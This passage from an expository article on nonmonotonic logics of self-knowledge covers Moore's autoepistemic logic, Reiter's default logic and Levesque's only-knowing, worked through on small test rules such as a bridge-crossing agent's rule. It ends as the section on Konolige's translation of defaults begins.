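# Nonmonotonic logics of self-knowledge and agents that act on what they can prove

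## Agents whose conclusions depend on what they fail to derive

Nonmonotonic logics of self-knowledge are formal systems for reasoners that use facts about their own reasoning as premises. In ordinary logic, conclusions depend only on the premises, but in these systems a reasoner may also conclude one thing because it does not conclude another. Computer scientists built most of these logics from the 1970s onward to represent common sense, and researchers on decision-making later found the same structure in programs that choose actions by proving statements about them.

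Suppose an agent stands at a river with a list of facts about the road, the weather and the bridge, and one rule: "If I cannot derive that the bridge is unsafe, cross." Nothing on the list bears on whether the bridge is safe. The agent therefore cannot derive that the bridge is unsafe, so it concludes that it crosses.

If we add the fact that the agent drives a heavy truck and that the bridge is unsafe if it crosses, the agent again starts with no derivation of "unsafe" and concludes that it crosses. From this and the new fact it derives that the bridge is unsafe, so the condition on which it decided to cross no longer holds. The rule's condition covers all of the agent's conclusions, including those that the rule helps to produce. The set of conclusions is therefore defined in terms of itself, because what the agent concludes depends on whether "the bridge is unsafe" is among its conclusions.

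Rules of this form are common and mostly harmless. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, collected many of them in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). One is a clerk's rule for reading an airline schedule: if the schedule lists no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, assume that there is none. The clerk needs such a rule because nobody could list all the flights that don't exist, which vastly outnumber those that do. But if the schedule might have gaps, a missing entry doesn't show that there is no flight. Likewise, if nobody would have told the bridge agent about a cracked pier, its lack of such a report doesn't show that the piers are sound.

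### Theories, derivations and fixed points

A theory is a set of sentences that a reasoner takes as premises. A derivation is a finite list of sentences in which each entry is a premise or follows from earlier entries by a fixed rule, such as inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A theory is consistent if one cannot derive both a sentence and its negation from it. In classical logic, a single contradiction allows one to derive every sentence. A sentence is consistent *with* a theory if one cannot derive its negation from the theory, so "it is consistent to assume that the bridge is safe" means "I do not derive that the bridge is not safe". Some early work starts from consistency and some from derivation or belief, but either can be used to express the other.

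K P means "I derive P" or "I believe P", where "I" refers to the theory or agent itself. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the agent's rule becomes ¬K Unsafe → Cross.

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from every larger set that includes it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001). This holds because adding unused premises to a derivation leaves it a derivation. Everyday reasoning often lacks this property. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) gives the example of a professor who usually has an espresso after lunch. At one o'clock you infer that she is in the campus café, but you give up the inference when you see people streaming out of the building because of a fire alarm. Reasoning in which an added premise can remove a conclusion is called nonmonotonic.

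The computer scientist Robert Moore explained the loss in cases involving K in a 1983 paper, which Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985) reprint in revised form in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Moore compares the operator to words like "I", "here" and "now". "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. Likewise, ¬K Unsafe is about whichever theory contains it. If someone adds a premise, the sentence is now about a different theory, and it may change from true to false.

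The usual way to handle the circle is to treat it as an equation. We guess a set of conclusions, count K P as true if P is in the guess and false otherwise, and then work out what follows from the premises. This procedure is an operator, a function that takes one set of conclusions and returns another. A set that the operator returns unchanged is a fixed point. The agent without the truck has four possible guesses if we list only the two basic sentences, "Unsafe" and "Cross". The table gives the results, first for the rule alone and then for the rule together with the premise that the bridge is unsafe.

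| Guess | Result from the rule alone | Result with "Unsafe" as a premise |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Cross | Unsafe, Cross |
| Cross | Cross (agrees) | Unsafe, Cross |
| Unsafe | neither | Unsafe (agrees) |
| Unsafe, Cross | neither | Unsafe |

Each column has exactly one fixed point. The agent crosses when it has only the rule, and adding the extra premise removes that conclusion. In general, an equation of this kind may have one solution, several or none. The main logics also differ in which fixed points they accept and in whether a guess is enough to make a condition of the form K P true.

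### Why deriving in stages fails

In a monotonic system, one can compute the conclusions instead of guessing them. One starts from the premises, applies the rules of inference in every possible way, applies them again to the results, and so on. A sentence that appears at one stage remains at every later stage, so the theorems are all the sentences that ever appear. As Moore and colleagues explain, this method fails when a rule has "not derived" in its condition, because a later step can derive the sentence that was missing when the rule was applied.

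Suppose the bridge agent, this time without the truck, has three premises: the river stands at six metres; at six metres the current undermines the piers; if the current undermines the piers, the bridge is unsafe. At the first stage the agent derives that the current undermines the piers. It has not yet derived that the bridge is unsafe, so its rule applies and it also concludes that it crosses. At the second stage it derives that the bridge is unsafe, but "cross" remains in its set of conclusions even though the rule no longer applies.

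This agent would avoid the problem if it applied the rule only after all its other inferences had run. That would not help the truck driver, because the rule's own conclusion leads to "unsafe". Another option is to recompute everything at each stage and drop any conclusion that has lost its support, but then the truck driver alternates forever. With nothing derived, it concludes that it crosses and that the bridge is unsafe. Once "unsafe" is derived, the rule no longer applies, so both conclusions are dropped and the rule applies again.

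A computation that derives conclusions in stages can settle on the wrong set. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, 2011) shows this with three premises: P, ¬K P → Q, and K Q → Q. Since P is a premise, ¬K P is false, and nothing else gives an independent reason for Q, so the sensible set of conclusions contains P but not Q. The computation, however, starts with nothing derived, so ¬K P is true at first and the first step derives Q along with P. At the next step ¬K P is false, but K Q is now true, so K Q → Q yields Q again, as it does at every later step. Both {P} and {P, Q} are fixed points, and the computation reaches {P, Q} because it began by treating P as unknown.

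Moore concluded that one should define the acceptable sets by a fixed-point equation instead of generating them step by step. Such a definition does not directly provide an algorithm or guarantee that an acceptable set exists. In *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, Moore (1984) acknowledges that it was hard to prove such sets exist because his first version was nonconstructive. Denecker and colleagues think he gave up on construction too early, since later mathematics supplies staged methods that avoid the error with Q.

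### Three test rules

Three very small theories show most of the disagreements among the logics. Let P be "I take the left road" and Q be "I take the right road".

The self-supporting rule is K P → P, or "If I derive that I take the left road, then I take the left road." The rule is true of a traveller who reliably carries out any plan he has concluded he will follow. It is less clear whether he may conclude from the rule alone that he takes the left road, although he would be right if he did. Denecker and colleagues compare the rule to the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can call either true or false without contradiction.

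In the self-defeating rule, ¬K P → P, the condition is negated: "If I do not derive that I take the left road, then I take the left road." A courier who fears an ambush might decide to take the left road whenever he cannot work out beforehand that he will. If he does not derive P, the rule gives him a reason to derive it, but once he does, the rule's condition is false and the reason is gone. Denecker and colleagues compare this rule to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". The truck driver at the bridge has the same problem indirectly, because ¬K Unsafe → Cross and Cross → Unsafe together imply ¬K Unsafe → Unsafe.

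The formulas ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P form a mutually excluding pair, which can be read as "If I do not derive that I take the left road, I take the right; if I do not derive that I take the right road, I take the left." In Reiter's 1978 version, the two are rules of inference, and the theorems depend on which rule one tries first. If one first notes that P is not provable, one infers Q and can no longer infer P, whereas starting from the unprovability of Q gives P alone. Reiter called such behaviour "clearly unacceptable" and demanded that a respectable theory give the same theorems whatever the order of derivation. His default logic, published two years later, does not meet that demand, because a theory may have any number of acceptable sets of conclusions, or none, as Brewka and colleagues present it.

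### Two readings of "I derive P"

The literature uses "I derive P" in two senses, which this report has so far treated as one. They differ exactly when an agent needs to establish that it does *not* derive something.

On one reading, K describes ideal self-knowledge. Moore and colleagues adopt Stalnaker's requirement that a rational agent's beliefs leave nothing further to infer. If the agent believes P, it believes K P; if it does not believe P, it believes ¬K P. The second condition is very strong, because it gives the agent complete and correct knowledge, without any search, of the infinitely many things it does not believe. Moore acknowledges that this idealization assumes unlimited time and memory and does not plausibly describe any finite agent, but he holds that the behaviour of rational agents ought to approach it as their resources grow. On this reading, the bridge agent simply knows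 that it does not derive "unsafe", and crosses.

On the other reading, "I derive P" means that a proof of P exists in a particular formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians write □P for the arithmetical statement that such a proof exists. The system can confirm that a sentence is provable by exhibiting a proof, but unprovability is much harder to establish. Reiter points out that no algorithm can list the non-theorems of arithmetic, so no general method can establish, for every non-theorem, that it is not a theorem. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. According to Brewka and colleagues, a systematic search in classical first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", eventually finds a proof of every valid sentence, but in first-order default logic a sentence can be a consequence even though no algorithm can establish that it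 is.

An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof inside the system that even one sentence is unprovable would also prove that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for any consistent system of this kind. A bridge agent that must prove ¬□Unsafe in its own system before crossing will therefore never cross, even if the bridge is sound. Prolog and other programming languages with this type of "not" avoid the problem by treating a failed search as the answer, which helps only when the search ends.

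K and □ also differ in which premises they refer to. Jon Doyle, one of the founders of nonmonotonic logic, had conjectured that the right logic for K would build on the modal logic G, which captures exactly how provability behaves in Peano arithmetic. He withdrew the idea in a one-page note, *Non-Monotonic Logic and System G* (1981). G describes provability from one fixed set of axioms, while a nonmonotonic logic has to describe what is and is not derivable from any set, as premises are added or removed. K is nonmonotonic because its reference shifts with the premises. If a premise is added to arithmetic, □ still refers to the old axioms, so no conclusion is lost. Results about □, above all Löb's theorem on systems that prove □P → P, therefore do not automatically carry over to K, nor do results about K carry over to □.

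### A short history

Reasoning from a failure to derive something predates the logics that formalize it. Brewka and colleagues trace it to Erik Sandewall, who in 1972 proposed rules of the form "A and Unless B ⇒ C" and noticed that they can lead to several sets of conclusions. Around the same time, Carl Hewitt's programming language Planner included an operator for failed inference. The field became established in 1980, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to it, with Reiter's default logic, John McCarthy's circumscription (which minimizes the exceptions to a rule and makes little use of self-knowledge), and a paper by Drew McDermott and Doyle. McDermott and Doyle wrote that paper, *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, with acting systems in mind, which must make predictions from incomplete information and later revise them. Moore thought their logic failed to capture what they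 intended, and he rebuilt it between 1983 and 1985 as autoepistemic logic. The journal version, *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore 1985), presents it as a model of an ideally rational agent's reasoning about its own beliefs. In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz applied the idea to logic programs with their stable models, now more often called answer sets. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes their explanation, which borrows Moore's words: these are "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". The provability reading was revived in the 2010s, when researchers in agent foundations began to study programs that search for proofs about the consequences of their own actions and act on what they find.

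## Moore's view: beliefs that agree with themselves

McDermott and Doyle offered their logic as a way to represent rules of thumb such as "most birds can fly". Moore instead read a rule with ¬K in its condition as a claim that an agent makes about its own beliefs. He rebuilt the logic around an ideally rational agent who accepts such claims and reflects on them.

### Rules of thumb and claims about oneself

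Moore's main example is his reason for believing that he has no older brother. He believes that if he had one, he would know, and he knows of none. Nobody told him that he has no older brother, and he did not work it out from evidence. If B is "I have an older brother", his premise is B → K B, which is equivalent to ¬K B → ¬B. Moore and colleagues call this autoepistemic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge or belief. They contrast it with a default inference, such as concluding that Moore is probably an eldest son because he is an MIT graduate and most MIT graduates are eldest sons.

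New information could overturn either conclusion, so both inferences are nonmonotonic. But the argument about MIT graduates can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, because Moore might be one of the exceptions. The argument about the brother can't, because if Moore has an older brother he has never heard of, his premise that he would know about any older brother was false.

McDermott's formula about birds is like the brother example. It says that a bird can fly if one can consistently assume that it can. McDermott glossed this as "most birds can fly", but taken literally it means that the only flightless birds are the ones the reasoner can infer to be flightless. Denecker and colleagues point out that either statement can be true without the other. Suppose that 95% of birds fly and that the agent knows nothing about one particular bird that doesn't. Then most birds can fly, but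 the formula is false. Conversely, an agent with a full list of the flightless birds could truthfully assert the formula even if most birds were flightless. The airline clerk's rule is also of this kind, since it is true if the schedule lists every flight and false otherwise.

Moore reads K as belief rather than knowledge, because an agent cannot always tell what it does not know. If it falsely believes P, it will also wrongly believe that it knows P. But it can still be right about which propositions it believes.

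### The equation

Once such a rule is a claim that can be true or false, one can ask which beliefs an ideal reasoner would hold after accepting it. Let I be the agent's premises and T the set of everything it believes. Marek and Truszczyński, in *Modal logic for default reasoning*, write Moore's answer as

T = Cn(I ∪ {Kφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Kφ : φ ∉ T}).

Here φ is any sentence, with or without K in it, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ∪ merges sets. Cn(X) is everything that follows from X by propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Propositional logic treats K P as a single unit with no connection to P, so the two added sets provide the connection. The set {Kφ : φ ∈ T} contains "I believe φ" for every φ the agent believes, and {¬Kφ : φ ∉ T} contains "I do not believe φ" for every other φ. The agent therefore reasons from its premises and a complete and correct description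 of its own beliefs. If the sentences that follow are exactly the beliefs it started with, T is an expansion of I.

The equality requires T to contain everything on the right-hand side, so the agent overlooks no consequence. It also requires the right-hand side to contain everything in T, so the agent holds no belief that it can't derive from the premises and the description. Moore and colleagues prove that this second requirement amounts to guaranteeing that if the premises are true, all of the agent's beliefs are true.

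McDermott and Doyle's original equation left out the set {Kφ : φ ∈ T}. Moore describes their agents as omniscient about what they do not believe, though they may know nothing about what they do believe. Such an agent can accept both "the bridge is unsafe" and "I do not believe that the bridge is unsafe" without contradicting itself. Adding the set gives the agent "I believe that the bridge is unsafe", which contradicts the second statement.

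Moore calls a set of beliefs a stable theory if it meets Stalnaker's requirement, so that nothing further can be inferred from it. Every expansion is stable, but a stable theory may include beliefs unrelated to the premises.

Moore shows that the K-free sentences in a stable theory determine all the rest. Two ideal agents who agree about the world therefore also agree about what they believe, what they believe that they believe, and so on. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) states that two different stable theories cannot be merged without contradiction. If P is in only one of them, that one contains K P and the other contains ¬K P. An ideal agent that learns a new fact about the world must therefore give up at least one old belief, namely that it did not believe that fact.

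If no premise contains K, there is exactly one expansion. Marek and Truszczyński describe how to build it in levels when the premises are consistent. The first level contains the K-free consequences of the premises, the second adds sentences that apply K to K-free ones, the third adds those with K inside K, and so on. Deriving in stages works here because no later level can add a K-free conclusion. Problems arise only when a premise makes a fact about the world depend on what the agent believes.

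### The same equation with possible worlds

T is infinite, which makes the equation hard to solve directly, so Moore gave a second version in 1984 that uses possible worlds. A world makes each basic sentence true or false. Let B be the set of worlds the agent considers possible. The agent believes P if P is true in every world in B, so B alone determines whether K P is true. This version leaves out no stable set, because the stable sets are exactly the sets of sentences that an agent could know in some situation of this kind, a standard result stated in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*.

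To test a candidate B, one works out which K sentences it makes true, and then collects all the worlds, inside or outside B, in which the premises hold with K read in that way. B is an expansion if the collected worlds are exactly B. In symbols,

B = {w : every premise is true at w, with K read off from B}.

One basic sentence gives two worlds and four candidates for B, and two give four worlds and sixteen candidates, so one can try them all. The candidates include the empty set, which represents an agent that considers no world possible and therefore believes every sentence, including contradictions.

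### Solving the test rules

For the rules with one basic sentence, P, the full check fits in a table. The row-by-row calculation is new here, but its results agree with those that Moore, Denecker and their colleagues report.

| Worlds left open (B) | Is K P true? | Worlds where K P → P holds | Worlds where ¬K P → P holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | no | both (agrees) | P true |
| only P true | yes | only P true (agrees) | both |
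| only P false | no | both | P true |
| none | yes | P true | both |

The self-supporting rule, K P → P, has two expansions. In the first, the traveller leaves both possibilities open, so he does not believe that he takes the left road. K P is then false, so the rule excludes nothing and both possibilities stay open. In the second, he believes that he takes the left road. K P is then true, so the rule excludes every world in which he doesn't take it, and he ends up with the belief he started with.

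The self-defeating rule, ¬K P → P, has no stable expansion. Once the courier believes that he takes the left road, the rule no longer excludes the worlds in which he takes some other road, so he loses his basis for the belief. Believing everything doesn't help, since K P is then true and the rule again excludes nothing.

A traveller who accepts both K P → P and ¬K P → P has exactly one expansion, in which he believes P. Together the rules are logically equivalent to P, because under them he takes the left road whether or not he believes he will. Moore's equation depends only on what follows from the premises, so it gives the same expansion for the two rules as for P alone. Marek and Truszczyński note that this equivalence fails for Kurt Konolige's "strongly grounded" expansions, a stricter class he designed to match Reiter's logic. The premise P has one such expansion, but the equivalent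 pair of rules has none.

For the mutually excluding pair, ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P, only the truth of K P and K Q matters, which leaves four cases:

- If the traveller believes neither P nor Q, both rules apply and he concludes both P and Q, so he does believe them.
- If he believes both, neither rule applies. No world is excluded, and he has no basis for either belief.
- If he believes P but not Q, only ¬K Q → P applies. It excludes the worlds where P is false and leaves Q open, which agrees with what he believed.
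- If he believes Q but not P, the same reasoning works with the letters exchanged.

So there are two expansions, one with P and one with Q. In the expansion with P, the traveller believes that he does not believe Q, but he does not believe that Q is false. The premises allow him to take both roads, one after the other.

The same shortcut works for any finite set of premises. TU Dresden's procedure lists the sentences that K applies to in the premises, guesses whether the agent believes each one, derives the K-free consequences, and checks the result against the guess. With n such sentences, there are 2ⁿ possible guesses. One of TU Dresden's examples adds the premise ¬K¬K P, "I do not believe that I do not believe P," to K P → P. An agent with no opinion about P would believe that it did not believe P, so the new premise rules that state out. In the only consistent expansion left, the agent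 believes P, even though neither premise gives any evidence about whether P is true.

### Beliefs that support themselves

When the traveller believes P on the basis of K P → P alone, the belief is its own support. Denecker and colleagues, who think that this is wrong for a logic of derivation, also give the best examples in its favour. One is the placebo effect. Suppose that a patient accepts two premises:

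- K Better → Optimistic
- Optimistic → Better

If a patient believes he is getting better, he is optimistic, and optimism makes him better. These premises have two expansions, one in which he believes he is getting better and one in which he has no opinion. Self-confidence has the same structure. A scientist who believes she can solve hard problems is happy, which makes her relaxed and therefore able to solve them.

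In these examples the belief helps cause the fact. Moore's guarantee therefore applies, and if the premises are true, the believing patient gets better. Anyone who forbids the belief must call it irrational even though it is bound to be correct. But the logic provides no reason to move from having no opinion to having the belief. In Denecker and colleagues' account, the patient acquires the belief by taking the placebo, not by inference. They add that a lack of self-confidence can sustain itself in the same way.

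The objection is that K was also supposed to mean "I derive". If K P means that P follows from the agent's premises, then in the second expansion of K P → P that claim is true although no derivation of P exists. The rule's condition doesn't include "not derived", so the rule can be applied in stages, like an ordinary rule of inference. Nothing is derived at the start, so the condition K P is never met and P is never derived. Moore describes ordinary rules of inference this way, so Denecker and colleagues argue that his equation conflicts with his own account. They conclude that solving the equation is necessary for an acceptable set of conclusions but not sufficient. Moore does require beliefs to be "grounded" in the premises, but he lets the agent use K P to derive P, which Reiter's logic does not allow.

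Marek and Truszczyński trace the problem to the set {Kφ : φ ∈ T}, which allows the agent to assume K P before it has derived P. They instead let the agent assume only the sentences ¬Kφ and add Kφ after it has derived φ. The rule K P → P then has one solution, the one without P.

This remedy fails if the agent also has perfect introspection about its own ignorance. Marek, Shvarts and Truszczyński show in *Modal nonmonotonic logics* that Moore's expansions come back when the agent reasons with the axiom ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, "If I do not believe φ, I believe that I do not." Take the self-supporting rule, and suppose that the agent's guess is consistent and contains P, and therefore also K P. The guess then does not contain ¬K P, so the agent may assume ¬K¬K P. By the contrapositive of the axiom, ¬K¬K P → K P, the agent derives K P, and the rule then yields P. P has supported itself, even though the agent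 assumed only that it does not believe ¬K P.

Moore accepts that an agent can acquire a belief first and justify it afterwards, but he also shows that this can go badly if the agent assumes that whatever it believes is true. Every ideal agent believes Kφ → φ for every φ, because it believes either φ or ¬Kφ, and the conditional follows from each. This is harmless as a conclusion, but Moore and colleagues warn that as a premise it can justify any belief at all. A short possible-worlds calculation, which they do not give, confirms this. With finitely many basic sentences, if "whatever I believe is true" is the agent's only premise, then the worlds satisfying it are exactly the worlds that the agent already leaves open, so every candidate B is an expansion. The bridge agent could believe that the bridge is safe, that it is unsafe or that the river is dry, and each belief would pass the test.

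Moore proves that adding the introspection principles K P → K K P or ¬K P → K¬K P to the premises never changes the expansions, because these sentences are already true of any ideal agent. Adding Kφ → φ can change the expansions because its truth depends on the world.

### "This is all I know"

A list of accepted premises does not by itself determine what an agent believes. An agent may accept ¬K Unsafe → Cross and also believe, for some reason not on the list, that the bridge is unsafe. It then could not conclude anything about crossing. Deriving Cross from the list requires the further assumption that the agent has nothing else to go on. Hector Levesque made this assumption explicit in 1990, and Denecker and colleagues call it the "All I Know" assumption.

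The possible-worlds equation requires B to equal the set of worlds that satisfy the premises. This equality combines two conditions. The agent accepts the premises if every world in B satisfies them, and it knows nothing more if every world that satisfies them is in B. Without the second condition, any set of worlds in which the agent believes the premises would be a solution.

Levesque turned the assumption into a sentence of the logic. His operator O means "I only know". The sentence O φ is true if the worlds the agent considers possible are exactly those in which φ is true. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) reports his main result, that the beliefs of an agent who only knows φ form an expansion of φ. Levesque could therefore reason within the logic about expansions, which Moore had described from outside it. He also extended Moore's account from propositional to first-order logic.

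In 1984 Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses had formalized the same phrase differently, as minimal knowledge. They consider all the states in which an agent believes the premises and select the one with the fewest beliefs about the world, which leaves the most worlds open. If no single state leaves open more than all the others, they call the premises dishonest, since nobody could truthfully claim to know only those premises.

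Levesque's condition and minimal knowledge differ most clearly when the only premise is K P, "I believe P". For Levesque, the worlds the agent considers possible must be exactly those in which K P is true. K P is about the agent's beliefs, so for a given B it is true in every world or in none. If the agent believes P, then K P is true in every world, so the agent considers every world possible and does not believe P. If the agent does not believe P, then K P is true in no world, so the agent considers no world possible and believes everything, including P. Both cases are contradictory, so no state satisfies the condition. Under minimal knowledge, the agent believes P and its consequences and nothing more. Denecker and colleagues see no obvious argument against that state if K describes an agent's beliefs, but they call K P plainly inconsistent if K describes what the premises entail, because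 K P provides no way to prove P.

The definitions also give different results for the test rules. The minimal-knowledge entries for those rules are new calculations from Halpern and Moses's definition.

| Premises | Only-knowing (same as Moore's expansions) | Minimal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| K P → P | believes P, or has no opinion | has no opinion |
| ¬K P → P | no possible state | believes P |
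| ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P | believes P, or believes Q | dishonest: two states tie |
| K P | no possible state | believes P |

Under minimal knowledge, an agent never holds a self-supported belief it could do without, which explains the result for K P → P. Given ¬K P → P, the agent believes P because it could not consistently believe that rule without also believing P. Moore also requires that the agent be able to derive P from the premises and its own beliefs. He defends this requirement in a related case, where the premises are P and P → K Q, "If P, then I believe Q." These premises have no consistent solution in McDermott and Doyle's logic, which they considered a defect. Moore replies that both premises could be true while Q is false, so they give an ideal agent no basis for believing Q.

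The differences in the table arise because Moore's logic and Halpern and Moses's give different meanings to "all". Moore described the chief difference between the two logics as one between belief and knowledge, but that does not explain the table. *Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents* shows that, for a single agent, minimal knowledge is the same whether the underlying logic requires everything the agent knows to be true or allows false beliefs.

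Halpern returned to the question in 1997, in *A critical reexamination of default logic, autoepistemic logic, and only knowing*. He compared the original definitions by Reiter, by Moore, by Levesque, and by Halpern and Moses with the intuitions they were meant to capture. He wrote that after fifteen years of research it was still far from clear how to model a given problem with these tools. According to a summary by Denecker and colleagues, he argued that the original intuitions had gaps and ambiguities and could be formalized in several nonequivalent ways.

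Denecker and colleagues reply that the choice is less open than this suggests. They argue that if K P means "P follows from my premises", one can work out the main logics systematically from a few basic ideas, and Moore's expansions are a poor fit. But this reply depends on settling what K means. They concede that, for an agent reflecting on its beliefs, "all I know" is a vague intuition, and that different ways of making it precise lead to different logics.

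## Reiter's view: every conclusion needs a derivation

If K P means "P follows from my premises", a reasoner should not use K P before it has derived P. Raymond Reiter's default logic enforces this, but it lets the reasoner use ¬K P without deriving anything, as long as P is absent from the reasoner's finished set of conclusions. Reiter (1979) presented it in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* as a logic of default assumptions, whose conclusions are beliefs that later observations may overturn. The argument that default logic is really a logic of self-knowledge came much later.

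### Defaults and extensions

A default is a rule of inference with an extra condition, written A : B / C. The reasoner may conclude C if it has derived A, the prerequisite, and can assume B, the justification, without contradiction. The name "justification" is slightly misleading, because B does not have to support C, only remain unrefuted.

In *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, Antoniou gives the example of German football organizers who use the rule Football : ¬Snow / TakesPlace. Under this rule, a scheduled game takes place if nothing indicates snow in the stadium. If the rule were an ordinary conditional with "no snow" as one of its conditions, the organizers would have to establish that there will be no snow, so they could never schedule a game in winter.

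A default theory consists of a set of facts, W, and a set of defaults, D. It is hard to specify what a default's justification, B, must be consistent with. Checking B against the facts alone is not enough. In Antoniou's example, someone belongs to both the Greens and an automobile club. By default, Greens don't like cars and club members do. Both justifications are consistent with the facts, so both defaults would apply and produce a contradiction. Checking B against the conclusions reached so far is also unreliable, because a later step may derive ¬B.

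Reiter's solution is to check justifications against a guess at the finished set. For any guess S, his operator Γ returns the smallest set U that meets three conditions:

1. U contains every fact in W.
2. U contains everything that follows from U by classical logic.
3. If A : B / C is a default, A is in U, and S does not entail ¬B, then C is in U.

An extension is a set E with Γ(E) = E. If a default has several justifications, each must pass the check separately. A default with no prerequisite only needs its justification to pass.

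The third condition requires the prerequisite A to be in U, the set under construction, but checks the justification B against S, which stays fixed. Every default whose justification is refuted by S therefore drops out, and the others become ordinary rules of inference, "from A, infer C". As Brewka and colleagues explain, one can then build Γ(S) in stages from the facts. This is safe because no later stage can change S. The reasoner still has to guess S, but every extension is grounded, meaning that each sentence in it has a derivation from the facts that does not presuppose that sentence.

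Taking the smallest sets that contain the facts and respect the defaults does not have the same effect, as Antoniou shows with the default that Australians drink beer. The set containing "he is Australian" and "he does not drink beer" respects the default, because the second sentence blocks it. No smaller set works, because without that sentence the default would apply and require "he drinks beer". The set therefore qualifies, even though nothing in the theory supports the claim that he doesn't drink beer.

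In an example from Brewka and colleagues, the only fact is that Jones is a professor, and the only default is Prof : Teaches / Teaches. Every extension consists of the consequences of the facts together with the conclusions of some of the defaults, so there are only two candidates.

- The first candidate contains Prof but not Teaches. The prerequisite is a fact and the candidate does not entail ¬Teaches, so the default applies. Γ returns a set with Teaches in it, which differs from the candidate.
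- The second contains both Prof and Teaches. The default applies again, and Γ returns exactly this set. It is the only extension.

If we add the facts that Jones chairs her department and that chairs do not teach, the facts entail ¬Teaches. This blocks the default, so the consequences of the facts form an extension. The other candidate adds Teaches, which makes it inconsistent. It therefore entails everything, including ¬Teaches, so the default is blocked there too. Γ then returns only the consequences of the facts, so this candidate is not an extension. The new facts have removed the conclusion that Jones teaches.

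### The test rules as defaults

K P in the condition of a rule becomes the prerequisite P. ¬K P becomes the justification ¬P, because one can consistently assume ¬P exactly when one does not derive P. The table compares the results with Moore's. The last row combines two of the rules and is a new calculation for default logic.

| Rule | As defaults | Moore's expansions | Reiter's extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
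| K P → P | P : true / P | two, with and without P | one, without P |
| ¬K P → P | : ¬P / P | none | none |
| ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P | : ¬P / Q and : ¬Q / P | two, one with P and one with Q | two, one with P and one with Q |
| K P → P and ¬K P → P | P : true / P and : ¬P / P | one, with P | none |

The self-supporting rule never applies. Its justification, "true", is consistent with any consistent guess, so the rule amounts to "from P, infer P", and nothing else derives P. Guessing that P is in the finished set doesn't help, because the guess is used only to check justifications.

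The self-defeating rule and the mutually excluding pair give the same results as they did in Moore's logic. The case-by-case check is the same, except that the justifications ¬P and ¬Q replace ¬K P and ¬K Q.

Groundedness removes the self-supported belief because that belief depends on itself through a prerequisite, and prerequisites need derivations. The self-defeating rule and the mutually excluding pair have no prerequisites. The circularity is in their justifications, which the reasoner only checks against its guess. Brewka and colleagues report that for defaults without prerequisites, Reiter's extensions match Moore's expansions exactly. Requiring derivations for K P therefore cannot change the outcome for these rules. Changing it would also require treating ¬K P differently.

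Groundedness also has a drawback, shown in the last row. Classical logic allows reasoning by cases, which makes the two rules together equivalent to P. Default logic does not allow this, because a rule can be used only after its prerequisite has been established. The self-supporting rule is therefore useless on its own, and adding it to the self-defeating rule does not help the courier.

### Defaults that always have an extension

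A default is normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion, as in A : B / B. The rule about professors is normal, and so is the airline clerk's rule, which assumes there is no flight if that assumption is consistent. Reiter proved that a theory whose defaults are all normal has at least one extension.

Antoniou's method for computing extensions makes the idea of the proof easy to see. The reasoner applies defaults one at a time and keeps two lists. "In" contains everything derived so far, and "Out" contains the negation of every justification used, which the reasoner must never derive. If a sentence is on both lists, the attempt fails. If no further default applies and the lists don't overlap, "In" is an extension.

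If the facts are consistent and all defaults are normal, no attempt can fail. Applying A : B / B puts B on "In" and ¬B on "Out", so the attempt would fail only if the reasoner later derived ¬B, which would make "In" inconsistent. This cannot happen, because a default applies only if its conclusion is consistent with "In". The reasoner always applies the first applicable default on a fixed list and continues until none is left, so every default that remains applicable is eventually applied, even if the list is infinite. If the facts are inconsistent, the set of all sentences is the only extension.

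The order of the list can affect the result. Suppose the clerk knows that a flight leaves in the morning or in the afternoon, but not which. A crude rule that denies every flight the clerk cannot derive would deny both and contradict what the clerk knows. With normal defaults, the clerk denies one flight and then derives the other, so there are two extensions. Brewka and colleagues note that different extensions of a normal theory always contradict each other, and that adding normal defaults never destroys an extension, though it may enlarge it.

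A default that is not normal puts one sentence on "In" and the negation of a different one on "Out", so a later step can refute its justification. Delgrande and Schaub give the example : ¬C / D in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic*. Alone, this default has an extension containing D. If we add : B / C and apply it second, it derives C, which is already on "Out" because the first default used ¬C, so the attempt fails. Applying : B / C first blocks the other default, so the only extension now contains C and not D. Adding a default can also leave a theory with no extension. The normal default : P / P has an extension containing P, but Antoniou shows that adding : Q / ¬Q leaves none, although P does not appear in the new default.

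Restricting oneself to normal defaults would avoid this, but they cannot express some ordinary exceptions. Antoniou's example is Bill, a high-school dropout. Typically dropouts are adults, and typically adults are employed. Two normal defaults lead to the conclusion that Bill is employed, which is unreasonable. One can block it by changing the second default to

Adult : Employed and ¬Dropout / Employed.

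This default is semi-normal, meaning that its justification implies its conclusion but may include further conditions, which another rule can refute. Delgrande and Schaub cite a result by Tomi Janhunen that any default can be turned into a set of semi-normal ones, so semi-normal defaults have no general guarantee either.

### Konolige's translation

Defaults look so much like Moore's formulas that one would expect a simple translation. Konolige proposed this one:

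A : B / C becomes K A ∧ ¬K¬B → C.

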